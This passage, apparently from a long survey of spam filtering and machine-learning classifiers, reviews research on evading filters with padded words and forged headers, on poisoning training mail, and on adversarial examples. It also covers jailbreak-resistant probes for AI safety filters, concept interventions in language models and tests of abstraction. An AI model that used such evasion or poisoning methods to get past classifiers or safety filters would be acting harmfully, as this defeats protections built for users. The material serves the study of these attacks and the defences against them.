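| After about 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers had done this so often that the average dictionary word had become a slight sign of spam. Well-chosen words could get spam past a filter even if the spammer had no access to it, but the best word list against naive Bayes was the worst against logistic regression, and vice versa. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed to add about 250 words to be reasonably sure of passing either. These numbers are estimates from the average weights of the words on each list.

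On ordinary mail, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could send test messages could evade it much more easily, because its weights were more extreme. Adding the word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail could move the median blocked spam message 63% of the way to the score needed to reach the inbox, compared with 13% for the equivalent word in naive Bayes.

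The difference probably comes from how the two filters set their weights. Naive Bayes counts related words separately, so a typical spam message gets a very high score and one innocent word barely changes it. Logistic regression can rely heavily on the few words that best separate the difficult cases. This makes it more accurate, but a spammer who finds those words needs very few of them to evade the filter. The average innocent word had about the same weight in both filters, so a spammer who guessed words had no such advantage against logistic regression.

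Lowd and Meek also trained a version of logistic regression that kept its weights smaller. A spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words to get past the filter, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have made the filter harder to evade but somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail.

These filters served all of Hotmail's users, so the results don't settle whether personal filters are as safe as Graham thought. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes trying to get past one user's filter. Adding random words got only 0.04% of his messages through. He found a small set of words that worked, but only by sending that user 10,000 messages and learning which ones arrived. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it lets a spammer reach 10 million mailboxes. It isn't reasonable to send 10,000 to reach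 one mailbox, so Graham was right that personal training makes evasion take a lot of work, but wrong that spam must imitate ordinary mail perfectly to get through.

### What retraining and splitting achieve

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. To test it, they padded each spam message with words from a list of 1,000 until it passed the filter or had 100 extra words. With the list that took more test messages to compile, the amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for logistic regression. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, with the spam among them padded in the same way. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the padded spam as they had of the original spam.

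This result is probably too favourable to the filters. Lowd and Meek chose the weight of the new examples based on performance on the test messages, and their simulated spammer kept using the same list of words after the filter had learned it. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining on padded spam can also increase false positives, since the padding uses words that legitimate senders use. Graham-Cumming reports an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that the filter ignore common words, which would leave it with the rarer and more personal ones that Graham had relied on.

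*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes another defence, a filter that splits each message into parts and blocks the message if any part looks like spam. Innocent words in one part then can't cancel suspicious words in another. This filter resisted padding better than ordinary logistic regression did. The simplest version cuts the message in half, so its success depends on where the spammer puts the padding, but other versions divide the words by how suspicious they are. The approach may also block legitimate mail that contains some spam, such as a message from a friend who forwards an advertisement and asks whether the offer is genuine.

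### Forged signs and misspelled words

A rule that looks for "refinance" misses "ref1nance" until somebody edits the rule. SpamAssassin's developers had to anticipate such variants by hand, and one of their rules matches four jumbled spellings of "Viagra" but would miss a fifth. A statistical filter can learn a new spelling from labelled spam. Graham found that breaking words up didn't help spammers much either, because fragments like "ke" are rare in legitimate mail and so become signs of spam.

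In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched fewer properties per message in the years after that release. Developers replaced rules quickly. The 2003 release dropped 347 of the 655 rules in the 2002 release and added 283.

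Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers noticed when a rule caught them and changed their methods. Some did, but developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so rules would also match less over time if spam changed for unrelated reasons. For example, the use of HTML code to disguise words declined after the end of 2003, but the rules against it first appeared in a 2004 release, which therefore can't have started the decline. Another trick, putting illegal characters in the subject line, became more common after SpamAssassin had a rule for it.

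A spam rule can keep working after it is published. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Mason (2005) followed one that recognised how certain spam programs marked the divisions between the parts of a message. It matched 17% of the developers' spam and no legitimate mail. The rule became public in May 2004 and shipped in a release that September, but a year after publication it still caught a good share of spam. Mason thought many spammers used pirated mailing software and couldn't get updates. He had picked this rule to show that some last, so it is weak evidence of how long the average rule lasts.

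Rules with negative scores created a different weakness. In version 2.50 of SpamAssassin, from 2003, the program that fitted the scores gave between −5 and −6.6 points to several signs of legitimate mail, such as a header naming a particular mail program. Any sender can write that header. The threshold was 5.0, so one forged line could cancel evidence that would otherwise have been enough to block a message. Spammers didn't need to guess the scores, which were public and the same for everyone who kept the defaults.

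Users soon reported the consequences on SpamAssassin's public bug tracker. SA Bugzilla's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003) includes a report of spam with a total score below zero. SA Bugzilla's *Spam not detected with USER_AGENT_MOZILLA_UA and USER_AGENT_PINE* (2003) describes spam that matched the tests for two mail programs at once. Because the total scores were so low, SpamAssassin also trained its naive Bayes component on these messages as examples of legitimate mail.

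The SpamAssassin developers first reduced the negative scores, then removed every rule with a negative score that a spammer could easily forge. Findlay (2003), one of the developers, announced that the only such rules in the next version would be the naive Bayes tests and two certification marks for senders. The developers expected the law to deter people from copying the marks, but Lerdorf's *Spamassassin* describes a flood of Viagra advertisements that matched the test for one of them. The naive Bayes component alone added 5.4 points, but the mark subtracted enough to bring the total down to 0.9.

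SpamAssassin's negative scores, which lower a message's spam score, had looked excellent on the mail used to set them, because spammers had no reason to forge the signs of legitimate mail until a popular filter used them this way. Past mail can show that a property separates spam from legitimate mail, but not how easily a sender could fake it, which a person can judge in advance. One contributor proposed grading SpamAssassin's tests by how easily a sender could fool them, from those that check headers anyone can add to those that check records the recipient's own server writes. This is a good reason to have people choose, or at least review, the features, whichever program sets the weights.

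### Poisoning the training mail

Anyone who can send mail to a filter that keeps learning can influence what it learns. In a poisoning attack, the sender aims to corrupt the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied attacks meant to make a filter block legitimate mail. The user might then switch the filter off or never see a particular message, such as a contract bid from the attacker's competitor.

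The attacker's messages contain many ordinary words. When the user correctly labels the messages as spam, the filter counts those words as evidence of spam. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and "meeting" occurs in 400 of the legitimate ones and 20 of the spam. The word favours legitimate mail by 20 to 1. If the filter then learns from 100 of the attacker's messages containing the word, the spam count becomes 120 out of 5,100, and the ratio falls to 3.4 to 1. The effect is larger for rarer words. A word in 20 legitimate messages and 1 spam message also starts at 20 to 1 for legitimate mail, but ends at about 5 to 1 for spam.

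Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a popular filter based on Graham's ideas. When hostile messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. They concluded that most users would gain nothing from such a filter. However, the attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the hostile messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training mail.

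To block a particular message, an attacker had to know some of its contents. When the attacker knew 30% of the words in each target message and sent 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

One of the two defences tested measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy and leaves out any message that lowers it too much. It identified every hostile message in the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single message, because the damage doesn't appear until the targeted message arrives.

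The second defence resets SpamBayes's two thresholds after each round of training. Messages that score between the thresholds are marked "unsure". Resetting the thresholds kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but almost all spam became "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were hostile. The attack had raised the scores of both kinds of mail and pushed them closer together, and moving the thresholds can't separate the scores again.

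Poisoning a filter so that it lets spam through seems harder. Graham-Cumming took a filter that learned from its own classifications and flooded it with spam containing random made-up words, which diluted the evidence against every real word. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was real, but that the known attacks were either impractical or could be defeated.

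### The same arithmetic in neural networks

Padding works because many small pieces of evidence can outweigh a few large ones. Neural networks also add up weighted inputs, often many thousands of them. Suppose a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and someone may change each input by at most e. The score rises most if they increase every input with a positive weight and decrease every input with a negative one:

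largest shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an e of 0.1, the largest shift is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1.0. If each change went up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be only about 0.03. The gap widens as inputs are added. With 100,000 inputs, the largest shift is 100 and the typical random shift is about 0.3.

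In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They argued that deep networks were vulnerable because they behaved too much like a weighted sum. Other researchers had suspected that the cause was how far the networks were from linear.

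Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of its inputs, so the weights show exactly which change of a given size pushes the result furthest towards the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. The same method produced an error rate of 89.4% in a neural network that recognised all ten digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

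Adversarial training means training a network on altered images as well as ordinary ones, creating new alterations as its weights change. In one experiment, it reduced the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, which is consistent with the fact that random changes mostly cancel out and so rarely give the network a difficult example. An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target network, since images altered to fool the adversarially trained network also fooled the original one 40.9% of the time.

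The linear account is less exact for networks than for logistic regression. A network that replaces negative results with zero behaves as a weighted sum only within small regions of inputs, and its effective weights differ between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an ordinary image to its altered version crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption that the two images lie in one region, but the arithmetic for weighted sums still holds, and a method derived from it still fools networks. A competing explanation is that networks use predictive features that people can't perceive.

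Classifiers that apply a written policy, including the safety filters on AI systems, are neural networks too, and people have found ways past them.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 186 image classifiers trained to resist small changes, all tested with the same set of attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column compares each robust network with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

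| Collection | Largest change per pixel | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy, under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, changes that people would barely notice reduced the most robust network's accuracy from 93.6% to 75.3%. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost six points, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

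These tests also limit the attacker to small changes to each pixel, but a spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still sells something. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a spam filter will catch rewritten messages.

A network that resists small changes doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers that were between 42% and 62% accurate under attack. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two suggested categories fitted. Each classifier predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least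 85% of the time.

The scores are near 50% partly because their average had to be 50%. Two classifiers disagreed about every image and people had only two options, so each answer matched exactly one classifier. More informatively, none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in generating the images. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

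## Whether learned features are abstractions

A classifier can agree with people about most inputs and still rely on properties that people ignore. Advocates of learned features usually claim that training produces abstractions as well as accuracy, and that these abstractions ignore differences irrelevant to the category and should therefore work on inputs unlike the training examples. Critics reply that networks mostly learn patterns specific to their training dataset.

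A classifier would score well on familiar inputs under either view, so high scores there can't show which view is right. Four narrower tests are more useful. The table applies them to a hypothetical feature, "costs nothing", in a filter whose training examples all used the word "free" for this idea.

| Test | What an abstraction should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change | Stay the same when only the form changes | It is present in "free", "FREE" and "fr.ee", and absent from "feel free to call" |
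| New instances | Cover cases that have no surface property in common with the training examples | It is present in "we'll cover the bill" |
| New combinations | Keep its meaning beside features it never occurred with in training | "No longer" reverses it in "no longer free" |
| Intervention | Change the decision as the concept would when someone alters it inside the model | Switching it off makes the filter treat a free offer like a priced one |

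A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others, and a tester can make each test harder by using inputs less like the training examples.

### Rules, word weights and the category itself

SpamAssassin's test for mentions of the Senate bill still matches when a spammer changes the spacing. It doesn't match "this message is legal under federal law", which makes the same kind of claim. The test's author probably had a general idea in mind, such as a sender who insists that the message is lawful, but the program contains only a pattern of characters. The abstraction may exist only in the author's mind, and it can improve the filter again only when the author writes another pattern.

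Some rules generalise better, such as one that blocks mail sent in a bank's name from any server outside the bank's list. It catches forgeries in every language, even when they share no words. It works on new forgeries because it checks almost exactly what makes them forgeries, which is that the bank didn't send them.

Any rule is easy to intervene on, since setting its score to zero removes its effect completely. Doing this to the Senate-bill test, though, removes only the effect of a string of characters, and other claims of legality count as they did before.

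The weight of a word in naive Bayes is even less abstract. The count for "free" gives no evidence about "complimentary", and "free" adds the same amount to the score even when it follows "no longer". Some weights help with new kinds of spam, as the weight for "republic" did in Graham's mail, but he could only partly explain why.

The category variable in naive Bayes is a better candidate for an abstraction. Suppose a program has to guess the missing words of a damaged message that contains "mortgage". One design links every pair of words directly, so that "mortgage" makes "unsubscribe" more likely without referring to spam. With 20,000 words, this takes almost 200 million links. Naive Bayes needs only 20,000, because it links each word to the category. "Mortgage" makes it more likely that the message is spam, which in turn makes "unsubscribe" more likely.

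Any information one word gives about another therefore passes through a single variable, which groups messages by what they share. This works well when one cause, such as somebody's wish to sell a loan, produces many of the words. But if "unsubscribe" and "Dear Friend" were each common in spam and never occurred together, this design couldn't represent that exception, while the design with direct links could. In a spam filter, a person supplies the category by labelling the mail, and the program learns only which words go with it.

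People's own categories don't seem to work like naive Bayes either. *Augmented Naïve Bayesian Model of Classification Learning* (Frey and Fisher, 2003) compared naive Bayes with people's choices in two earlier experiments. In one, each item had four properties, each coded 1 or 2, and belonged to category A if its last two codes were equal. The spam that mixes French and English has the same structure. Naive Bayes explained 18% of the variation in people's choices in this experiment, and 7% of the variation in their errors in the other. A version that could also use combinations of properties explained 92% in both.

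The published figures also suggest that people had only partly abstracted the pattern. People put each training item in the right category at least 95% of the time. On new items, they chose category A an average of 64% of the time when the last two codes were equal and 39% when they differed. If they had fully grasped the pattern and relied on it, those figures would have been close to 100% and 0%. A network that only partly passes the tests may therefore do no worse than a person would.

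### How layers could produce an abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has given one of the most detailed accounts of how a network could form abstractions. Writing about image networks in 2018, he took up the old puzzle of how experience could supply a general idea that fits all triangles, when every triangle anyone has seen has particular sides and angles. A mental picture can't be that general idea, because it too would have particular sides and angles.

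Buckner answers that the general idea of a triangle can be a series of transformations instead of a picture. After enough transformations, all triangles have similar representations, which differ from those of other shapes. He calls this "transformational abstraction" and argues that image networks do it by alternating two operations.

The first operation combines simple parts, so that a unit responds to, for example, two edges that meet in a corner. The second takes the largest output from several neighbouring copies of that unit. If four copies output 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the result is 0.9. If the corner moves slightly and the outputs become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, the result is still 0.9, so the exact position no longer matters. Later layers repeat both operations on larger parts of the picture, and the representation becomes less and less sensitive to such differences.

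Buckner's account explains well how a feature can stay the same when an irrelevant detail of the input changes. But the network ignores position because its designers built it to. Training determines whether it ignores most other differences, such as texture or background, and does not push it to ignore those that help predict the labels. The account therefore shows that a network can form abstractions, but not that it will form the ones its users want.

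### Shortcuts

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image network can easily ignore the wrong feature. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified these pictures by shape, but a standard network usually classified them by texture. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicted the category, it relied mainly on shape. The same kind of network can therefore learn either feature, depending on the training pictures.

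In a review the following year, Geirhos and colleagues argued that many failures of neural networks share this cause, which they called shortcut learning. A network that recognises cows in pastures may miss a cow on a beach, because in the training pictures grass predicted the label as well as the animal did. They advised researchers not to credit a network with an ability until it has passed tests in which the shortcut and the intended feature would lead to different answers.

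A much-repeated story illustrates the same point, but it has several versions and no confirmed original source, so it should not count as evidence. In the story, an army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to recognise the weather instead because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days.

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published the best-known test for shortcuts in language. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first nearly always does follow, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs for which this fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a leading pretrained network at the time, was about 84% accurate on ordinary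 held-out pairs but below 10% on most kinds of misleading pair. Guessing would have scored 50%, so BERT was consistently applying something like the shared-word rule.

Later results make this look less like a fixed limit. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs, but between 0% and 66% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object. Held-out accuracy did not show which copies had learned more than word overlap. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that larger pretrained networks did better on misleading pairs, mainly because they learned from the few training examples that contradicted the shortcut. When such examples were scarce, pretraining gave no advantage.

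These experiments used networks that are now old, and generative classifiers relied less on shortcuts in the tests on bird pictures and online comments. The results still count against any general claim that learned features are abstractions, and equally against the claim that they can't be, since the training data and even chance affected whether a network learned abstractions.

### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

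People can recognise a shortcut such as grass, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks also use features people can't recognise. They took a small picture, for example of a dog, and chose another category at random, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the picture still looked like a dog, so the label seemed wrong.

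They built an entire training set in this way and trained a new network on it. It gave the right answer for about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. In the training set, only the small pixel changes connected each picture with its label. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them.

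Some learned features that mean nothing to people still predicted the category in new pictures from the same source. This undermines the sceptical argument that such features must be accidents of the training examples. But the features don't survive irrelevant changes, because an alteration that people hardly notice can reverse them.

One reply is that a feature can be useful without resembling a human concept. A detector of malicious domain names doesn't need to use the cues a person would use, and a pattern in a scan that no person can see might be a good sign of disease. This seems right when something other than human judgement, such as a later biopsy, can settle the category. But people decide what counts as spam. A network's feature may match their concept in every past message and differ from it in the next one, and spammers have a reason to look for messages where the two differ.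 For such categories, resembling the human concept is part of what makes a feature useful.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on shifted data

Researchers can also look for concepts inside a network. A language model represents each position in a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which its layers update in turn. A linear probe is a logistic regression that takes those numbers as its features. If a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

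A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from many thousands that it learns from a large amount of text. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept. If so, a classifier that used only a few latents should generalise better to shifted data than a probe, which can rely on any chance pattern in its training examples.

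Two teams tested this in 2025, and both found the opposite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on eight tasks and tested them on altered examples, such as translations or sentences with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Plain logistic regression did better overall. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best latent had a .99 chance of ranking a random sentence with the phrase above one without it, but this fell to .64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase, so it represented something closer to an English expression than a concept.

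Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, using some jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into helping) for training and others for testing. They also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A classifier based on a single latent could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on both.

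These results are bad for sparse autoencoders but fairly good for learned representations. A probe that only reacted to alarming words would have failed on the harmless requests that quoted them, so the activations contained information that remained usable when the wording changed considerably. The team had used the autoencoder to find and remove formatting differences, such as final brackets, that revealed the answer, and this may have helped the probe. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model represents harmful intent as one concept or the probe combines many.

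A probe that works on all other inputs can fail on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) analyses networks that store more concepts than their activations have numbers. As an invented example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the network represents "invoice" as (1, 0), "discount" as (0, 1) and "threat" as (1, 1). If invoices and discounts never occur together in training, a probe can learn to recognise threats perfectly. But if a shop then sends an invoice with a discount, its activation is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the probe classifies it as a threat. No other choice of weights would help, because the discounted invoice and a real threat have the same activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so exact collisions should be rarer, but those activations also have to represent a great many concepts.

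### Altering a concept inside a model

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Intervention tests directly whether it does. In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports many such interventions. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point.

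They then gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured the amount of each direction in the activation, a and b, and exchanged them:

new activation = old activation + (b − a) × spider direction + (a − b) × ant direction

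If a is 3 and b is 0.5, this removes 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 of "ant", and leaves everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers checked whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer, "8", by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number.

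The researchers also tested whether one feature works in many combinations. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, takes this as evidence that the model uses one shared representation to answer the different questions, since editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer. However, across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps made the right new answer the most likely one in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

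Another contrast with the latent for "living room" is that the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active when the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". At least some features therefore work across languages, although this is a single case.

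For these concepts, interventions and new combinations provide stronger evidence than a probe can. It is harder to tell whether the features cover new instances, because the link between webs and spiders must have been common in the models' training text, and outsiders can't check which cases were new.

The same experiments give a reason for caution about classifiers. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, so it was evidently using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

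When the researchers removed the ten most active directions of this kind at each position, the model became much worse at multi-step reasoning, but it could still classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical about as well as before. If a language model sorts email the way it classifies sentiment, its decisions may hardly depend on the concepts that researchers have learned to swap. The features they do depend on could be abstractions of another kind or shortcuts. Applying a policy with many exceptions takes several steps of reasoning, so it might depend more on the swappable concepts, but the researchers did not include it in the fourteen tasks they tested.

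### Puzzles with an intended concept

Some researchers infer abstraction from success at puzzles designed to require it. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. By 2026 the leading models scored highly even on ARC-AGI-2, a substantially harder successor. Their scores are strong evidence that they can find rules that work, though these may not be the rules the puzzle designers had in mind.

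In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as text, produced the right grid in 77.1% of tasks, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw the grids as pictures. But even the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did.

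One task, for example, was to output the colour in the middle of a row. The text version represented colours by arbitrary numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 in effect chose the second-smallest number among the colours that occurred least often. For a row coded 3, 5, 8, this gives 5, which is also the middle. For 5, 3, 8 it still gives 5, although the middle is now 3. The model answered the actual puzzle correctly, so a test that marked only answers would not have shown that it used a different rule.

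When the models received pictures instead, o3's accuracy at the same setting fell to 5.6% without programming tools, but a substantial share of the models' rules described the intended concept. The models had trouble applying the rules and often misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts when they worked from pictures, whereas it had overstated it in the other format.

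The comparison with people is imperfect. People never saw the number codes, so they could not have used the order of the numbers as a pattern, though someone given only lists of digits might well have done so. The study also had people's rules only for tasks they had solved correctly. A model might not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although rule and answer agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined.

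*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with more inputs per rule, which makes lucky shortcuts less likely to succeed. It has 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids, on the same 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the openly available models tested, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-27B would have solved all ten in about 63% of tasks if it had either found the intended rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely, and in about 1% if its errors had been spread at random. Its actual rate was between the two, so it probably had rules that worked for some grids and not others, or made slips in applying the right ones.

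Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represented the tasks internally. The representations formed clear groups, mostly based on the operation a task required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. Tasks about "inside and outside" did not group together, even though an independent person correctly identified which of the 16 concepts a task was meant to test 96.75% of the time. The groups included tasks with quite different rules and scenes, so they are abstractions in a reasonable sense, though they differ from the concepts the designers used to organise the tasks.

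### Results that would move each side

An experiment on a spam filter could combine these kinds of evidence. Suppose a language model applies the sample policy against "Promotion without user request or relationship". Researchers would use only English emails from shops to look for a direction that represents whether the recipient asked for the message. They would then alter that direction while the model classified emails in other languages about products not mentioned in the first set.

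If the direction represents the concept, adding it should change the verdict on an unwanted promotion from "spam" to "legitimate". It should not change the verdict on an invoice or a letter from a friend, which the policy allows anyway. Changes of the same size in random directions should have little effect. If most of the verdicts that should change did, and the others stayed the same, critics would find it harder to describe the feature as a regularity of shop emails.

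Unchanged verdicts would count against the advocates' view if the model still classified accurately, because they would suggest that the filter was using something else, as the model did when it continued the Spanish passage. Advocates would then have to find the features it did use and test them in the same way. One failed search would not show that no such features exist, because the sparse autoencoders missed information that a plain probe could find.

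Another experiment could test the claim that it doesn't matter whether features resemble human concepts. Researchers would train one classifier on features that people can recognise and another on features that they can't, choosing the features so that both classifiers were equally accurate on held-out data from the same source. They would then test both on data from new sources. If the classifier with unrecognisable features lost no more accuracy than the other, the case for requiring human-like concepts would be weaker. If it lost much more, a person's ability to recognise a feature would be useful evidence that the feature will remain predictive on new sources.

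## What can be read from each classifier, and what reading it achieves

People must know which features a classifier uses before they can judge whether those features are sensible. How hard it is to find out depends on the kind of classifier and on what they want to know, such as why one message went to the spam folder, how the classifier works as a whole, or which inputs it will get wrong.

A short rule list helps with all of these. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that a program learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see at once why the list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences.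 She can also see that it ignores how long ago the offences were. It will therefore probably be wrong about many 60-year-olds whose four offences date from their twenties, but she can only work this out if she already knows that people tend to commit fewer crimes as they age.

| Classifier | Why it decided one case | How the whole classifier works | Where it will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | The rule that matched | Visible in full | Often visible to someone who knows the subject |
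| Rule score | The tests that matched and their points | Hard to grasp with hundreds of tests | Partly visible, such as signs that are easy to forge |
| Naive Bayes | The words and how far each moved the odds | Thousands of weights, too many to read | Partly visible, such as names peculiar to one mailbox |
| Network | Only an approximation | Only fragments | Mostly found by testing |
| Language model with a policy | Written reasons, which may not be the cause | The policy is readable but the model is not | Vague wording is visible, other faults need tests |

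Naive Bayes weights are easy to list but can mislead a reader about how the filter works as a whole. They don't show which words occur together, so the reader can't tell from them where the filter counts the same evidence more than once, which is one of the method's main faults.

### What a score or a probability means

Graham's complaint that nobody knows what a SpamAssassin score means was fair in 2002, but the scores that Stern's perceptron produced from 2004 do have a rough meaning. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 5 and a bias of −2, the perceptron's sum is

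f = −2 + 0.4 × score

Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of spam by e^0.4, or about 1.5. A score of 5 corresponds to a spam probability of .50, and a score of 10 to .88. These figures are approximate, partly because the training mail contained extra copies of some legitimate messages.

Some scores come with a table that converts points to risk. Rudin shows a five-item score for predicting arrest within three years of release, in which 1 point means a 50.0% risk, 2 points 73.1% and 3 points 88.1%. A program chose the items and their points, but a person can add up the points by hand.

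Graham's probabilities also need interpretation. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the messages it rates at .9 are spam. Graham calculated a 99.97% probability of spam for a message with both "sex" and "sexy", which implies that about one such message in 3,200 is legitimate. If "sex" adds no information once a message contains "sexy", the correct probability is the .99 for "sexy" alone, which implies one in 100. The risk of a false positive would then be 32 times what the filter's figure implies.

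This kind of overconfidence is common. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared the probabilities from many learning methods and found that naive Bayes pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to run the filter on labelled mail it didn't train on and adjust its probabilities to match the results. If only 90% of the messages it rates at .99 are spam, that rating should be changed to .90.

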